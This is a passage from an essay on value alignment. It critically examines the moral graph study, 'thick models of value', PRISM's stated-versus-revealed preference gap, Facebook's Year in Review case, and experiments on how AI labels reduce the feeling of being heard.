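Five hundred Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and politics, tried the method. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and its arrows formed only one small loop. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, 70.3 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent had gained respect for the other participants.

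Participants also saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. That is impressive for a study that asked about abortion. However, an appendix presents what seems to be the same figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. This is a much stronger claim, since someone can think her card was placed fairly and still prefer her own value.

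Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that values learned from experience would rank highest. They found 60 conversations in which someone had had an abortion or considered one. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among these people, and it rose in the PageRank ordering as more participants voted. This is encouraging, but it is a single case. The 60 conversations also produced 20 different values, and only 22 per cent of them, about 13 people, arrived at "Informed Autonomy", so most people who had faced the same decision described a different value.

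Another test was of whether values carry over to new situations. People chose cards from a different question about as often (38.3 per cent of the time) as cards from their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. But the program showed people cards similar to the one they had written, whatever question those cards came from. The cards might also be general enough to suit almost any conversation, which would count against the claim that they give specific guidance.

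The stories are probably the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 writes each one so that the change looks like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test for this by giving other participants an equally convincing story in which the parent starts with curiosity and learns the importance of discipline.

Even an accurate graph represents what a population endorses in a context, not what matters to one member of it. One woman's card, "Religious Adherence", lost in her part of the graph to "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider each person's own relationship with faith and conscience. The winning card may be a better rule for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, but it doesn't record what matters to her.

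A group's values can still help a system find out about a person. A card for the newly bereaved might well include looking for signs of whether they want to talk about the person who died, and a program that followed it would ask. Meyer similarly suggested that Facebook could have left the picture blank, asked people whether they wanted to preview their year, and let them answer "no", "later" or "never". As he points out, asking isn't hard, even if it may be impossible to detect reliably in advance who wants to see a review.

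### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), a larger group that includes all three inventors of the moral graph, have since argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* for a family of such methods, which they call "thick models of value". They want AI systems, companies, markets and governments to respond to what people value, and they think information about values gets lost on the way. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with friends, but the platform measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and the market tracks quarterly revenue. The Year in Review is a small example of the first loss, where a platform measures engagement instead of what the user values.

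Edelman and colleagues criticize two common ways of representing values. One is to record preferences, as developers do when they ask people to rank a model's answers. A ranking doesn't include the reasons behind it, so a choice made out of ambition looks the same as one made under social pressure, and a compulsion to scroll looks the same as a wish to scroll. The other is to write values down as text, like the principles in an AI company's constitution. Suppose a constitution tells a model to "be helpful to users", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The phrase doesn't specify which of these is helpful. Values written as text can also include slogans that express loyalty to a political side rather than anything a person lives by.

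A thick model would restrict what can count as a value without determining which values are right, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. Edelman and colleagues describe several such restrictions. A model might accept only criteria that people see as part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth". It might require a norm to have a real role in a community, or a new value to correct some mistake in an old one. An assistant with a thick model of "healthy living" might ask whether the user cares about the joy of being active or about better test results, rather than assuming the latter.

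Part of their criticism of text also applies to the moral graph. They warn that in a long conversation with a model, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said for themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. The chatbot that interviewed the Christian woman kept making such suggestions, for example that she seemed to value the process of maturing and reflecting. A fixed format for values can keep slogans out, but it doesn't show whether a value came from the user or the model.

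Edelman and colleagues want to separate values like love and responsibility from "tastes, fleeting fads, addictions", but this could also exclude things that matter to a particular person. Chastain warns against dismissing small things such as crossword puzzles and chocolate, which the philosopher Susan Wolf considers too trivial to make a life meaningful. He argues that they can bring people back to themselves on a bad day. If a widow does the crossword every morning because she and her husband always did it together, a model that classified this as a taste would miss one of the most important facts about her.

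A thick model might not have spared Meyer either. It should preserve values like love for one's child, but a system could represent that love in detail and still infer that he would like to see her picture, because it lacked a fact about him at that time. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, and list as an open question whether values obtained this way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways its users would endorse.

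### Records that are wrong, out of date or unused

All these methods rely on people to say what matters to them, and people can be wrong about it. Chastain gives the example of someone who expects a trip abroad to make her feel whole, but the emptiness returns once the excitement wears off. In another of his examples, someone stays in an abusive relationship because it gives her stability and an identity, though it is destroying the sense of connection she hopes to get from it. He holds that personal meaning depends on a feeling, but that judging a thing meaningful is not enough to make it so. If he is right, a sincere statement that something matters deeply is good evidence that it does, but may still be mistaken.

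PRISM offers some evidence of a gap between what people say matters to them in general and what they base their choices on in particular cases. How important participants rated a quality in the survey was only weakly related to how much they said it counted when they chose between actual answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have caused this. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that participants misjudged what matters to them. Someone who considers creativity unimportant in a chatbot might still value it when asking for a bedtime story.

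A system that ignores what people say and watches what they do can also go wrong, as Facebook did with Meyer's photograph. Behaviour is often ambiguous, like the patient's habit of opening alerts from a cancer forum at two in the morning. When a person's words and behaviour conflict, it is usually sensible to ask them about it.

A record can also go out of date. Chastain calls meaning "a moving target", because people and their circumstances keep changing. The woman in the interview would have written a very different card in college. A photograph that might have delighted Meyer in May was painful to him by December. A record of what matters to someone therefore needs a date and an easy way to correct it. This favours asking the person at the time, as in Meyer's approach, over building a detailed profile and relying on it for years.

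Finally, a system may have a correct record and still not act on it. Each time the reader who kept seeing the picture of the two dead parents clicked "I don't want to see this", the app crashed, and when it reopened the picture was back. Either the answer never reached Facebook's records or it had no effect. Language models may fail to act on a value even when they can describe it, and more information about the user wouldn't fix that. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on their graph for later work. When Meyer proposed asking people for their choices, he added that Facebook should then honour those choices.

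### Whether a reply that matters was meant

People can also make the inference in the opposite direction. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day and feels deeply understood may reason like this:

1. This reply means a great deal to me.
2. A reply can mean a great deal to someone only if whoever produced it meant it.
3. So the machine meant it.

"Means" in the first step refers to personal significance, and "meant" in the others refers to speaker meaning. The second step is a premise that links the two, and Meyer's case is a counterexample to it. The greeting and the photograph affected him deeply, but he was clear that nobody had intended to hurt him. He wrote that it would have been wrong coming from a person but was "just unfortunate" coming from code.

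A weaker link is more plausible. A reply may matter to someone partly because she *believes* somebody meant it. Psychologists can test this by giving people the same reply and varying what they believe about its source.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives and gave them a reply written by either another person or an AI system. The researchers labeled the replies independently of who had written them, so some AI replies were labeled as human and vice versa. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when replies were labeled as AI-written.

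*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that the author was human and others that it was an AI. People who thought a human had written to them rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings. The results held for replies of different lengths and from different language models.

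These results count heavily against treating the feeling of being understood as evidence that someone meant the words. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, AI wrote all the replies, so no human had felt anything for the recipients when producing them, yet people gave higher ratings to replies falsely labelled as human-written. Whatever was or wasn't happening inside the AI can't explain why the same sort of reply was rated differently under different labels. Yin and colleagues likewise found that people's beliefs about the author could counteract the effect of who the author really was.

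The experiments also support the weaker link, since the label should have made no difference if only the content of the words mattered. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about her, which are the parts of a reply that seem to depend most on someone meaning them. A general tendency to think less of anything labelled "AI" would not easily explain that pattern. When people wanted emotional engagement, they also consistently chose to hear from a human.

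These were short exchanges with an unknown author, so they may not tell us much about someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year. Suppose the patient writes to a hospital helpline the night before her scan. The reply includes "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening", along with advice to bring her letter and not to eat after midnight, and it helps her sleep better. If she later learns that a program wrote it, the advice about the letter is still just as useful, but she may feel that nobody was there to be sorry.
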